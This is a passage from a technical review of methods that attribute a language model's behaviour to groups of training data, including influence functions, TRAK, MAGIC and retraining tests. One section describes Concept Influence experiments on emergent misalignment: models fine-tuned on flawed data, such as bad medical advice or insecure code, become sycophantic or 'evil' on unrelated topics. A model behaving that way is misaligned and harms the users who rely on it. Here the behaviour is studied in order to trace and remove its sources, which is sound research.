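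Researchers can also let an algorithm form the segments. Ley and colleagues compared random groups with clusters based on the raw inputs, the model's internal representations, or gradients at the network's last layer. Gradient clusters gave the best results when the researchers retrained without the top-scoring groups. In groups of 64, the highest-scoring random group had about as many documents with negative scores as with positive ones, while the highest-scoring gradient cluster had only positive ones. But a gradient cluster depends on the model that produced the gradients, and it rarely matches anything a developer could buy or license.

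### Choosing a stand-in for the capability

A benchmark may have thousands of items, so researchers usually average their query gradients. A document's dot product with the average gradient equals the average of its dot products with the separate gradients, so one dot product per document replaces thousands. But averaging can hide opposing effects. A corpus that helps with algebra and harms geometry to the same degree scores zero on a mathematics benchmark. Averaging also gives more weight to items with large gradients, which are often the ones the model gets badly wrong.

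Researchers normally use the loss on the correct answer as the target for gradient methods, although most people care about accuracy. Accuracy changes only when an answer switches between wrong and right, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Ley and colleagues define group attribution for any function of the parameters, including accuracy and fairness measures, but the gradient version needs a function that changes smoothly.

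Loss and accuracy can move by very different amounts. If the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the loss falls from 1.20 to 0.80, but the model still answers wrongly if another option has a probability of 0.50. On a question with two options, a rise from 0.48 to 0.52 lowers the loss by only 0.08 but corrects the answer. A corpus can therefore have a high influence score for the loss and add little accuracy.

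Benchmark items also tie the score to their particular wording, and influence methods often favour documents that share words with the query. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead measures influence on an abstract behaviour. Each layer of a language model represents text as a list of numbers, called activations, and the method uses a direction v in the space of activations that can track a trait such as sycophancy. Researchers can find v by training a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell sycophantic text from other text. They can also take it from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many separate features.

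The strength of the concept in a text x is f(x) = v · a(x), where a(x) stands for the activations. Concept Influence puts the gradient of this quantity where an influence function has the query gradient:

concept score(z) = −∇f(x)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇L(z)

With the minus sign, which Kowal and colleagues leave out, a positive score means that training on document z strengthened the concept.

The full calculation is as slow as an ordinary influence function, so Kowal and colleagues derive faster versions. They replace the Hessian with the identity matrix and ignore how parameter changes carry over from one text to another. The result measures how far the document's loss pushes the activations along v. They approximate this with the projection difference, which compares the activations for the training answer with those for the model's own answer. The fastest version, the vector filter, uses only the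 activations for the training answer, so it doesn't account for whether the model already behaves that way. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores by retraining. They fine-tuned two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half had flaws such as bad medical advice or insecure code. Training on such narrow data can make a model misbehave on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then removed the highest-scoring examples, fine-tuned again, and had another language model rate how "evil" or sycophantic the replies were. For the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets, and the versions that need less computation often matched ordinary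 influence functions.

These were short fine-tuning runs on individual examples, and the target was a personality trait. To apply the method to a capability such as arithmetic, a researcher would first need to find a direction that reliably tracks it. Even then, a corpus might strengthen the direction without improving the model's answers.

### Sum or mean

In the two-checkpoint TracIn example, one unit of code scored 0.25 and one unit of books scored 0.3375. Suppose the training set contains 100 units of code and 20 of books.

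| Segment | Units | Mean score per unit | Summed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100 | 0.25 | 25 |
| Books | 20 | 0.3375 | 6.75 |

Code has the higher sum, but books have the higher mean. A corpus's sum estimates how much of the fall in query loss came from training steps on that corpus. It is the right figure for dividing credit for an existing model, or for estimating the effect of raising the whole corpus's weight by one per cent.

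The mean estimates where one more unit would help most. If the token budget is fixed, replacing one unit of code with one unit of books would gain an estimated 0.0875. This rate applies only at the present mixture. Replacing all 100 units of code would probably gain less than 8.75, because additional books would increasingly repeat what the model had already learned.

A novel may have 100,000 tokens and a code file 500, so an average score per document is a poor guide to which data to add under a token budget. Dividing each segment's summed score by its number of tokens makes the segments comparable, but only if the document scores come from losses summed over tokens. If a researcher averages the loss within each document first, a short file and a novel count equally, although training gave the novel far more weight.

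### Dividing gradients by their length

Dividing every gradient by its length turns the dot product into a cosine, so a few garbled documents with very long gradients can no longer dominate a segment's score. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes LESS, a method for selecting fine-tuning data, as comparing compressed gradients in this way.

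The drawback of using cosines instead of dot products is that the scores no longer add up to the fall in loss. Making this change in the TracIn example, with the same learning rates, gives these scores.

| Segment | Original score | Score from cosines |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.25 | 0.089 |
| Books | 0.3375 | 0.142 |
| Web | −0.205 | −0.112 |
| Sum | 0.3825 | 0.120 |

Normalising the gradients doesn't change the ranking here, but only the original sum estimates the fall in query loss, because a real training step uses the gradient at its full length. After normalising, a page that the model already predicts almost perfectly counts as much as a page from which it still has a lot to learn.

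The order of normalising and averaging also matters. Suppose a segment contains one document with gradient (10, 0) and one with gradient (0, 1), and the query gradient is (0, 1). Normalising each document first and then averaging gives a score of 0.5. Averaging first and then normalising gives about 0.1, because the long gradient dominates the average. To limit outliers within a corpus, a researcher therefore has to normalise document by document. Doing so makes the scores useful for finding relevant documents, but unsuitable for estimating each corpus's share of an improvement.

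### One gradient for a whole group

Computing a separate gradient for every document is slow, and it is unnecessary if only the total matters. Ley and colleagues' Generalized Group Data Attribution (GGDA) computes one gradient per group. For an influence function, the group score is

group score(S, q) = (1/n) × ∇L(q)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇[Σ L(z)], with the sum over the documents z in segment S

The gradient of a sum of losses equals the sum of the separate gradients, so this score is exactly the sum of the document scores. The same holds for TracIn, which leaves out H⁻¹ and repeats the calculation at each checkpoint. (In their experiments, Ley and colleagues used only the last checkpoint.)

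The speed-up comes from running many documents through the network together. Computing separate gradients for n documents takes n forward and backward passes, while computing them for k groups takes k passes. Ley and colleagues found that one pass over a batch takes roughly as long as one pass over a single document, and they report speed-ups of up to 10 to 50 times. The times below are for groups of 1,024 examples.

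| Method and task | Separate gradients | One gradient per group | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, MNIST digits | 311 s | 6.6 s | 47× |
| TracIn, CIFAR-10 images | 492 s | 35 s | 14× |
| TracIn, text classification with BERT | 1,043 s | 100 s | 10× |
| Influence function (LiSSA), CIFAR-10 | 827 s | 443 s | 1.9× |

The last row shows a limit on the speed-up, because LiSSA spends much of its time approximating the inverse Hessian, and grouping documents doesn't shorten that step. Batch size sets another limit. A group that exceeds the processor's memory needs several passes, so the speed-up cannot exceed roughly the number of documents in a batch. Pretraining corpora are far larger than any batch, so for them the method amounts to one ordinary pass over the data, which still takes far fewer resources than storing billions of separate gradients. The researcher gives up the document scores,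 and so can't see whether scores within a group conflict.

TRAK is more complicated. It compresses each gradient by random projection and averages its scores over several models. In place of the Hessian it uses a matrix built from the compressed gradients. In the simplified form that Ley and colleagues use, this matrix is

F = Σ g gᵀ, with the sum over all documents

where g is a document's compressed gradient and g gᵀ is the table of all products of its entries. The document's score is the compressed query gradient times F⁻¹ times g. Ordinary TRAK scores can still be added up, because every document's score uses the same F. But building F takes separate gradients, which GGDA is meant to avoid. Ley and colleagues therefore build it from the group gradients, and the result no longer equals the sum of the document scores.

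The difference can be large. Suppose that 100 code documents each have the gradient (1, 0), 20 books each have the gradient (0, 1), and the query gradient is (1, 1). The ordinary F has 100 and 20 on its diagonal. Each code document scores 1/100 and each book 1/20, so each segment's scores sum to 1. The group gradients are (100, 0) and (0, 20), and the matrix built from them has 10,000 and 400 on its diagonal. Code now scores 100/10,000 = 0.01 and books score 20/400 = 0.05, five times as much, although the two segments tied under the ordinary F.

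Ley and colleagues expect the error to be small when the gradients within a group point the same way, so they recommend gradient clusters. In this example the gradients within each group are identical, and the error comes entirely from the unequal group sizes. Groups of equal size would only rescale all the scores by the same factor. Dividing each group's term in F by its number of documents would correct the error in this example, but it would not help where opposing gradients within a group cancel.

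A second difficulty is that a matrix built from 24 groups can describe at most 24 directions. If the compressed gradients are more than 24 numbers long, the matrix has no inverse without an added damping term. Even the 64-number gradients that Ley and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 would be too long for groups of 1,024, which divide the 50,000 training images into only about 49 groups. A researcher scoring a few dozen corpora would probably face the same problem. It is safer to estimate F from a sample of individual gradients and use group gradients only for the final dot products.

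### Why the effects of groups do not add up

A correct sum of influence scores can still be a poor estimate of the leave-group-out effect. One reason is overlap between corpora, as the earlier example of three corpora showed. Another is that documents can complement each other. For example, a collection of proofs and a guide to their notation may each do little for a benchmark unless the model is trained on both.

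Heo and colleagues show how both effects arise in a simple classifier. Two similar examples with the same label are redundant because the second repeats the evidence of the first. If their labels differ, the examples are complementary because together they indicate where the boundary lies.

When positive and negative effects within a segment nearly cancel, a modest error in either can change the sign of the total.

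Removing a large segment of the data also reduces the curvature of the training loss, so the model's parameters move further than the influence function predicts.

In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) measured the resulting errors by retraining. They used logistic regression on five datasets of 1,800 to 55,000 training examples each, for tasks such as spam detection and image classification. For each dataset, they formed 1,700 groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the examples. They chose many coherent groups, such as clusters and examples with similar features, to make the approximation fail.

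The summed scores ranked the groups well, with rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.99 against the actual effects. Their magnitudes were often far off, and they usually underestimated the effect of removing a group. When a group is added instead, the scores tend to overestimate its benefit.

To explain this pattern, Koh and colleagues compared the influence function with a Newton step, which recalculates the curvature after removing the segment. Let g be the segment's summed gradient divided by n, and let C be the segment's contribution to the Hessian H. The estimated changes in the parameters are

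influence function: u = H⁻¹ × g

Newton step: (H − C)⁻¹ × g

On most of the datasets tested, the Newton step came close to the results of retraining, so most of the error came from using the curvature from before the group was removed. If the group consists of copies of one example in a two-class linear model, the correction multiplies the predicted effect by 1 / (1 − s), where s is the fraction of the curvature in that example's direction that comes from the copies.

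| Segment | Summed influence | Share of curvature s | Effect after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2 | 80% | 10 |
| Y | 3 | 10% | 3.3 |

The ranking reverses here because the values of s differ greatly between segments. If they were similar, the sums would all be too small by a similar factor and the ranking would still be correct. Koh and colleagues also constructed cases in which the influence function and the Newton step have opposite signs. Their theory allows much worse rankings than they observed on real data, and they left the reason for the difference as an open question.

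Summed document scores need caution when a corpus is unusual. If one segment contains nearly all the Welsh text, it probably supplies most of the curvature in the directions that matter for Welsh. The sum would then underestimate that segment's effect more than it would for a segment with many substitutes.

Koh and colleagues also scored naturally occurring groups. In MultiNLI, a set of 392,702 sentence pairs written by crowdworkers, they treated each worker's examples as a group. The scores had rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.86 with the groups' actual effects on different genres of text. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence, and some workers' examples improved results on one genre but worsened them on another. On a dataset about chemicals and diseases, however, groups with more examples did have more influence. The size of a corpus is therefore an unreliable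 substitute for measuring its effect, and the ranking of contributors depends on the chosen benchmark. The MultiNLI model was simple and only 50.4% accurate, so the result is weak evidence about which workers would help a better model.

### Corrections to the sum

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, correct the estimated change in the parameters. They add the next term of the series of which the influence function is the first. With p for the segment's share of the training examples, their estimate for removal is

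change in parameters ≈ [(1 − 2p) × u + H⁻¹ × C × u] / (1 − p)²

The dot product with the query gradient then gives the predicted rise in query loss. The term with C accounts for the curvature lost by removing the segment. A random group's share of the curvature is about the same as its share of the data, and the formula then agrees with the Newton step. The formula underestimates the effect of a small segment that supplies most of the curvature in its own direction. For a segment with 10% of the data and 80% of the curvature, the formula roughly doubles the original estimate, while the Newton step multiplies it by five.

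Basu and colleagues removed 1.6% to 60% of the training set, retrained the model, and compared the actual effects with their estimates, mostly for the prediction on one misclassified test example. For logistic regression on MNIST, the correction raised the correlation with the actual effects by more than 55% when half of the data was removed. For groups drawn from a single class, it raised the correlation by at least 15% at every group size. But on a small neural network with two hidden layers, neither the plain sum nor the corrected score correlated significantly with the results of retraining.

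Heo and colleagues keep the original estimate of the parameter change and correct the next step, from the parameters to the benchmark. With H_q for the Hessian of the query loss, their estimate is

effect of removal ≈ ∇L(q)ᵀ × u + ½ × uᵀ × H_q × u

The second term is a sum over all pairs of documents in the segment. A pair contributes a positive amount when the two documents change the model in similar ways. When data is added, the first term changes sign but the second does not, so similar documents yield diminishing returns.

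Heo and colleagues say that this term explains why sums underestimate the effect of removing similar examples. It can be only part of the explanation, because Koh and colleagues found the same underestimation when they measured a linear model's raw prediction, for which H_q is zero and the pair term vanishes. In that case, the changed curvature of the training loss must be responsible. The pair term does fit their finding that underestimation was inconsistent for groups whose removal lowers the test loss. Where the query loss curves upward, the term increases the estimated harm of harmful removals and reduces the estimated benefit of helpful ones.

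The tests covered six combinations of dataset and model, with models ranging from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small image network. Heo and colleagues chose groups of similar examples, which are the hardest case for summed scores, and retrained each model from scratch. Their estimate had the highest rank correlation with the actual effects in all six settings, improving on summed influence functions by up to 0.67. Summed TRAK and TracIn scores did about as well as summed influence functions, whose correlation ranged from strong on MNIST to almost zero in the harder settings. Adding Basu and colleagues' correction either changed the correlation little or lowered it substantially.

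They also used the pair term to choose 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. The average score over seven tasks was 66.9, compared with 63.0 for a random choice and 57.3 for the examples with the highest individual influence. This is good evidence that ignoring redundancy can make a selection worse than a random one. It is only indirect evidence that the estimated group effects are accurate, because nobody compared predicted and actual effects at that scale.

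Cancellation within a group is the subject of Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*. They divide the segment into clusters by gradient and estimate the parameter change for each cluster separately. At first these changes, d₁ to d_k, still add up to u. The method then gives each one a weight and chooses the weights together:

change in parameters = α₁ × d₁ + … + α_k × d_k, with the weights α that minimise ½ × δᵀ × (H − C) × δ − gᵀ × δ

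Here δ is the combined change, and H and C are approximations that ensure a usable inverse. Without the restriction to k directions, the minimum would be at the Newton step, so the method looks for the best approximation to that step that the clusters allow.

Correcting each cluster separately can fix errors that a single factor for the whole segment cannot. Suppose that removing one half of a segment would raise the query loss by an estimated 5, and removing the other half would lower it by 5. The estimates sum to zero, and multiplying that sum by any factor still gives zero. If the halves affect separate directions and supply 10% and 50% of the curvature in their respective directions, the corrected effects are 5.6 and −10, so removing the whole segment would lower the loss by 4.4.

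Choi and colleagues tested random groups on logistic regression, a small network for MNIST and ResNet-9. They measured accuracy with R², which has a maximum of 1 and penalises errors in magnitude as well as order. With two clusters, the median R² rose from 0.891 to 0.945 for logistic regression with 30% of the data removed, and from 0.965 to 0.975 for ResNet-9 with 1% removed. On MNIST, a single factor gave 0.993 and two clusters gave 0.995. The plain sum also tended to have a larger error when scores within a group varied more, so a wide spread of document scores is a sign that the sum may be inaccurate.

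These gains were measured against the proximal Bregman response function, not against retraining. This function keeps the model's other predictions close to what they were, and according to Bae and colleagues it is what influence functions actually estimate. Better agreement with it does not necessarily mean better agreement with a model trained from scratch. The groups were also random, which favours the plain sum, whereas real corpora are coherent.

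None of the four studies compared predicted and actual effects for the removal of a pretraining corpus from a language model.

| Study | Models in the test of group effects | Groups | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Logistic regression | 0.25–25% of the data, mostly coherent; also natural groups | Real retraining |
| Basu and colleagues | Logistic regression; one small neural network | 1.6–60%, random or from one class | Real retraining |
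| Heo and colleagues | Logistic regression to ResNet-9 | Similar examples | Real retraining |
| Choi and colleagues | Logistic regression to ResNet-9 | 1–30%, random | Proximal Bregman response function |

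## Tests that retrain on random subsets

Researchers can rarely afford to retrain a large language model without one of its corpora, so most tests of attribution methods use smaller models and leave out random documents. The usual measure of accuracy, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), compares the outputs of models retrained on random subsets of the data with the outputs a method predicts by adding up influence scores.

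### Calculating the score

*TRAK* sets out the procedure for a single test example.

1. Draw random subsets of the training set, all of the same size.
2. Train several models on each subset and average their outputs on the test example.
3. For each subset, add up the influence scores of the training examples in it.
4. Rank the subsets by average output and by summed score, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

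A correlation of 1 means the method ranked the subsets perfectly, and 0 means it did no better than chance. In the paper's tests, the researchers used 100 subsets, each containing half of the training set, trained five models per subset, and averaged the correlations over 2,000 test examples. They used log(p / (1 − p)) as the output, where p is the probability of the correct answer, because sums of scores approximate this quantity better than they approximate the loss.

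Suppose six training documents, A to F, have influence scores of 3, 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2. A researcher draws five subsets of three documents and retrains the model on each.

| Subset | Summed score | Average output | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, D | 5 | 2.1 | 1 | 2 |
| A, C, E | 3 | 2.4 | 2 | 1 |
| B, C, F | 1 | 1.2 | 3 | 4 |
| A, E, F | 0 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| D, E, F | −3 | 0.9 | 5 | 5 |

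Four of the five subsets are each one place out of order, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4. With m subsets, the rank correlation is 1 minus six times this sum divided by m × (m² − 1). Here that is 1 − 24/120, so the LDS is 0.8.

Five subsets are far too few. Even with 100, random guesses produce correlations that vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Averaging over thousands of test examples reduces this noise, but a researcher who cares about one benchmark score has only one correlation, so an LDS of 0.2 would be weak evidence.

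### TRAK and its competitors in 2023

TRAK treats a network as a linear model whose inputs are compressed gradients. The 2023 TRAK paper compared the method with earlier ones on CIFAR-10 and on QNLI, a task in which a model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The QNLI models were fine-tuned from BERT, a small language model from 2018. Times are for one graphics processor.

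| Method | CIFAR-10: models | Minutes | LDS | QNLI: models | Minutes | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 20 | 20 | 0.271 | 10 | 640 | 0.416 |
| TracIn | 20 | 60 | 0.056 | 1 | 284 | 0.077 |
| Influence functions | 1 | 20,000 | 0.037 | 1 | 18,000 | 0.114 |
| Datamodels | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 |

The paper concludes that TRAK can match datamodels with 100 to 1,000 times less computation. In this table, TRAK scores higher than datamodels and takes 125 times less time on CIFAR-10 and 275 times less on QNLI. But these datamodels were far from their best, and with enough retrained models they overtake TRAK. TRAK also improves with more models, reaching 0.413 on CIFAR-10 and 0.589 on QNLI with 100 models.

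TracIn's scores were close to chance. In a further experiment on a version of CIFAR-10 with only cats and dogs, the researchers removed the matrix that TRAK uses in place of the Hessian, and TRAK's LDS fell from 0.499 to 0.056, the same as TracIn's on that dataset. Most of TRAK's advantage therefore seems to come from this matrix, which adjusts each score for the rest of the training data.

The comparison was less fair to influence functions, which the researchers calculated from only the network's last layer because using more layers made the calculation diverge or run out of memory. When they restricted TRAK to the last layer, its LDS on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.413 to 0.120, so the restriction may explain much of the low score for influence functions. The QNLI models were also unusually easy to attribute. The researchers trained them with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW and raised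 the LDS by removing a final non-linear step.

A method can make good predictions for subsets without scoring individual training examples accurately. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between TRAK's scores and the datamodel weights of individual images was only 0.26, even with 100 models. It was 0.03 for influence functions and 0.00 for TracIn. Independent errors in thousands of scores partly cancel when a researcher adds the scores up, which is encouraging for corpus scores, but an error shared by all the documents in a corpus does not cancel.

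### Removing the examples that TRAK ranks highest

Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining tests more directly whether those examples mattered. In 2023, *TRAK* did this with mT5-small, a multilingual language model with 300 million parameters. The researchers fine-tuned it on about 1.56 million encyclopedia abstracts and chose 50 facts that it got right only after this fine-tuning. They removed one of three sets of abstracts, fine-tuned the original model again, and measured its accuracy on the 50 facts.

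| Abstracts removed | Number | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 500 highest TRAK scores for each fact | 17,914 | 34% |
| 500 best matches for each fact by keyword search (BM25) | 18,146 | 10% |
| All abstracts labelled as stating one of the facts | 10,780 | 12% |

TRAK was much worse than keyword search at finding abstracts that state a fact, yet removing the abstracts it chose hurt the model over three times as much as removing those chosen by keyword search. The paper suggests that the model may combine facts from several abstracts or learn from their wording. For example, a sentence saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help the model learn that a person from Korea is Korean.

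This is good evidence that TRAK found text that contributed to the answers, and a reason not to identify a capability's sources by subject matter. The size of the effect is less certain, because the researchers selected facts that a fine-tuned model had answered correctly, and another run might miss a few even with all the data. Removing a similar number of random abstracts would have shown how many. But random variation is unlikely to explain the gap between 34% and 10%, since each figure is an average over eight models.

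A similar test used CLIP, a type of model that matches images with captions. Removing the 400 training pairs (less than 0.5% of the data) that TRAK ranked highest for a given image and caption lowered the similarity between that image and caption by 0.36 on average. Removing the 400 pairs most similar to them lowered it by 0.11, and removing the pairs TracIn ranked highest had no significant effect.

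### Larger groups and shorter training

Ley and colleagues also used removal rather than LDS to test how well attribution works when each gradient covers a whole group of examples. They removed between 1% and 20% of the training examples, starting with the highest-scoring groups, and measured how far test accuracy fell after retraining. On CIFAR-10, gradient clusters of 4, 16 or 64 examples identified important data about as well as individual scores did, while random groups did worse.

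Much larger groups sometimes did no better than chance. The next table shows how well gradient clusters of different sizes identified wrong labels, where a score of 0.5 is chance.

| Method and data | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, CIFAR-10 | 0.700 | 0.702 | 0.704 | 0.705 | 0.707 |
| TracIn, MNIST | 0.637 | 0.646 | 0.650 | 0.642 | 0.529 |
| Influence function (Fisher matrix), QNLI | 0.667 | 0.695 | 0.684 | 0.605 | 0.508 |
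| TRAK, CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.490 | 0.486 | 0.482 | 0.497 |

No group size is safe for every task. Clustering probably keeps mislabelled CIFAR-10 images together, so little is lost by scoring them as a group, but large MNIST clusters may mix mislabelled images with good ones. A corpus defined by source or licence is less uniform than a gradient cluster, so these results are a best case for group scoring.

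TRAK did no better than chance at every size, including for single examples. Ley and colleagues suggest that their ten models were too few, but TRAK's own tests achieved a good LDS on QNLI with ten. A likelier cause is that they compressed each gradient to between 16 and 64 numbers, while the original tests used at least 4,000. Detecting wrong labels is also a different task from predicting the output on a separate test example.

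Scoring examples in groups worked better than scoring them individually for choosing which data to discard. When Ley and colleagues removed the 75% of QNLI examples with the lowest individual TracIn scores, accuracy fell to 46.4%, worse than guessing between the two answers. With groups of 1,024 examples, accuracy was 83.3%. Individual scores ignore redundancy, so the remaining examples may be too similar. But the comparison did not include removing 75% of examples at random, and large groups may have done well simply because they left a more varied sample.

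Another way to reduce compute is to calculate scores on a proxy model that is smaller or trained for less time than the model of interest. *TRAK* tested shorter training on CIFAR-10, with 100 models in each case.

| Passes over the training data | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDS | 0.100 | 0.204 | 0.265 | 0.293 | 0.308 |

Training for ten passes over the data gave 86% of the LDS reached with 25 passes, so a proxy that has completed less than half of its training can be useful. One pass gave a third. Taking several checkpoints from each run also saved time: 100 checkpoints from five runs scored 0.329, against 0.355 for 100 separate runs. All these proxies had the same architecture as the full model, so the results are evidence about shorter training and cannot establish that data effects in a small language model carry over to one with a hundred times as many parameters.

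### Approximate unrolling

TRAK approximates a model's behaviour near its trained parameters and does not trace the training that produced them. Unrolled differentiation, the family of methods that includes SGD-influence, traces a document's effect through every later training step. This takes a lot of computation, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) introduced SOURCE, which avoids most of it.

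SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the Hessian as constant within each one. (These are stretches of training time, unrelated to corpus segments.) According to *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025), it also assumes that gradients and curvature vary independently within a segment. The many separate steps then reduce to one formula per segment. For a document that pushes a parameter with a constant gradient of 1 over K steps, the total movement is

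movement = [1 − (1 − η × λ)ᴷ] / λ

where η is the learning rate and λ the curvature. This simple case shows how the method relates to TracIn and to influence functions. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the estimates are as follows.

| Curvature | TracIn (η × K) | Influence function (1/λ) | Unrolled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 9.95 |

Where the loss curves steeply, later training undoes most of the parameter's initial movement, so TracIn overestimates the net movement tenfold. Where the loss is nearly flat, the influence function overestimates it 100-fold because it calculates where the parameter would end up after unlimited training. The unrolled estimate is right in both cases. This is consistent with the paper's finding that SOURCE had its clearest advantage on networks that had not converged or had gone through several stages of training,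 both of which are usually true of language models.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues derive influence functions as a limit of unrolled differentiation without assuming that the loss surface is bowl-shaped, so the connection holds more generally. This better justifies using influence functions on neural networks, but a training run that stops early is still some distance from that limit.

### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, remove the approximation and differentiate through the entire run. They give each training example a weight, normally 1, and calculate the exact slope of the final output with respect to every weight. The calculation works backwards:

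1. Calculate how the output depends on the final parameters and the optimiser's running averages.
2. Reload the state before the last training step, and calculate how each example in that batch affected the output through the step.
3. Carry the dependence back through the step, and repeat until the start of training.
4. Add up each example's contributions.

To predict the output without a set of examples, the method adds up their slopes and subtracts the total from the original output.

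Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC against TRAK and EK-FAC, an influence function method that approximates the Hessian efficiently. They removed random examples, retrained, and calculated the LDS with the loss as the output. When they dropped 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the existing methods scored about 0.25. On Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned to follow instructions, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the others did no better than chance. Results on GPT-2 were similar. These scores cannot be compared directly with TRAK's from 2023, because the earlier test dropped half of the data and averaged five models per subset.

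MAGIC's accuracy declined as the share of data removed rose towards 20%. An exact slope describes very small changes in weight, whereas removing an example reduces its weight to zero. In the earlier case of two identical documents, each has an exact slope of 0.0625, but removing either one raises the loss by 0.094. The method is therefore no longer almost perfect for a corpus that makes up a fifth of the training data.

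For one test example, MAGIC takes three to five times as long as training the model, or about 15 minutes on CIFAR-10. TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower, but their running time barely rises with more test examples, whereas MAGIC needs a new backward pass for each. This matters less for a capability, because MAGIC can analyze any single number, including the average loss over a benchmark, in one pass. That pass gives a slope for every document and therefore for every corpus. For a large language model, three to five times the cost of pretraining is still prohibitive for most developers.

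The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not make the slope change sharply. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, and Ilyas and Engstrom point out that no method based on adding up scores can be accurate for them. They found that running a few hundred steps of ordinary training before the attribution starts often fixes the problem, but the method then assigns no credit to the data in those steps. Smoothness can still fail over a long run, as it did in Lee and colleagues' pretraining experiment.

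### Random variation between runs

Two runs on the same subset give different outputs, and influence scores cannot predict that difference. Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

expected error = (prediction − average output)² + variance between runs

A better method can reduce the first part but not the second. This puts a ceiling on the correlation. Let V be the variance of the true average output between subsets, N the variance between runs on one subset, and r the number of runs per subset. A method that predicts every average perfectly would have a correlation with the measured outputs of

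ceiling = √[V / (V + N / r)]

The formula is for an ordinary correlation, but a rank correlation behaves similarly. If N is four times V, the ceiling is 0.45 with one run per subset, 0.75 with five and 0.91 with twenty. An LDS of 0.4 would then be close to the ceiling with one run per subset, but far below it with twenty. When *TRAK* repeated its test with one model per subset instead of five, the scores were indeed lower overall.

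Removing less data lowers the ceiling further. If the effects of training examples are additive, dropping a random 1% of them produces about 1/25 as much variance between subsets as dropping half. In the same example as above, the ceiling with five runs would fall from 0.75 to 0.22.

Ilyas and Engstrom avoid the ceiling by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that retraining on the same subset always gives the same model. This setup, which they call single-model attribution, makes an LDS near 1 possible. It suits questions about one finished model, such as what a corpus contributed to it. But a developer planning the next model wants to know the effect on a typical run, which the result for one run may predict poorly. MAGIC can estimate the typical effect by averaging over runs with different random seeds, but this multiplies the compute required. TRAK already averages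 over several models, so its low score in the MAGIC tests may be partly because the two methods estimate different things.

An LDS based on averaged outputs also doesn't measure how well a method predicts changes in the spread of results, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues want attribution to cover.

### Why a high LDS does not validate a corpus score

Random subsets differ in which documents they contain but have almost the same mix of sources. Suppose a training set has a million documents, 200,000 of them code. A random half contains 100,000 code documents on average, with a standard deviation of only 200. In nearly every subset, code makes up between 19.9% and 20.1% of the data. The test therefore never comes close to training a model without the code.

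As a result, a method can have a nearly perfect LDS and still miss most of what a corpus contributes. Suppose each of the million documents changes the output by its own amount, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every code document adds a further 0.1 because it is code. Across random halves, the individual amounts make the output vary with a standard deviation of 500. The shared effect of code contributes a standard deviation of only 20, because the amount of code hardly changes from one half to another. A method that gets every individual amount right but misses the shared effect would have a correlation of 0.999 with the true outputs. Yet removing all the code would lower the output by about 20,000, while the method would typically predict a change of a few hundred in either direction.

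This failure occurs even though the effects in the example add up perfectly. In real data, overlap between corpora is a further source of error. The failure occurs whether researchers randomly drop 50% of the documents or 1%. To test a method's predictions about corpora, they would have to keep or drop entire corpora.

The LDS also depends only on rank order. In the six-document case, multiplying every influence score by 1,000 would leave the LDS at 0.8. So would adding 10 to every score, because each subset has three documents and every sum would rise by 30. All six documents would then appear helpful, although two had negative scores before. With subsets of equal size, the LDS cannot show whether the training data helps or harms on average, or by how much.

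When Ilyas and Engstrom plotted predicted losses against actual ones, the predictions from TRAK and EK-FAC were off in scale by at least an order of magnitude, and the researchers had to rescale them to fit on the same chart. MAGIC's predictions needed no rescaling. A developer can use a correct ranking to decide which of several similar documents to keep, but needs the size of the effect to decide whether a corpus is worth its price.

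## Tests that remove or unlearn a whole corpus

The most direct way to test whether a corpus drove a capability is to train one model with the corpus and one without it, then compare the capability in the two models. The difference is the corpus's leave-group-out effect. The result depends on whether and how the researcher replaces the removed data, and on how many times they repeat the runs.

### Keeping the comparison fair

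Isonuma and Titov (2024), in *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models*, compared two ways of leaving out a corpus. Their training set had 320,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens from eight corpora. The largest, a collection of web pages called Pile-CC, supplied 96,000 sequences, and the smallest, which included Wikipedia, supplied 16,000 each. At eight sequences per step, one pass takes 40,000 steps with all eight corpora, 28,000 without Pile-CC, and 38,000 without Wikipedia. The model trained for one pass without Pile-CC would do worse even if Pile-CC were no better than average text, because its training would be 30% shorter.

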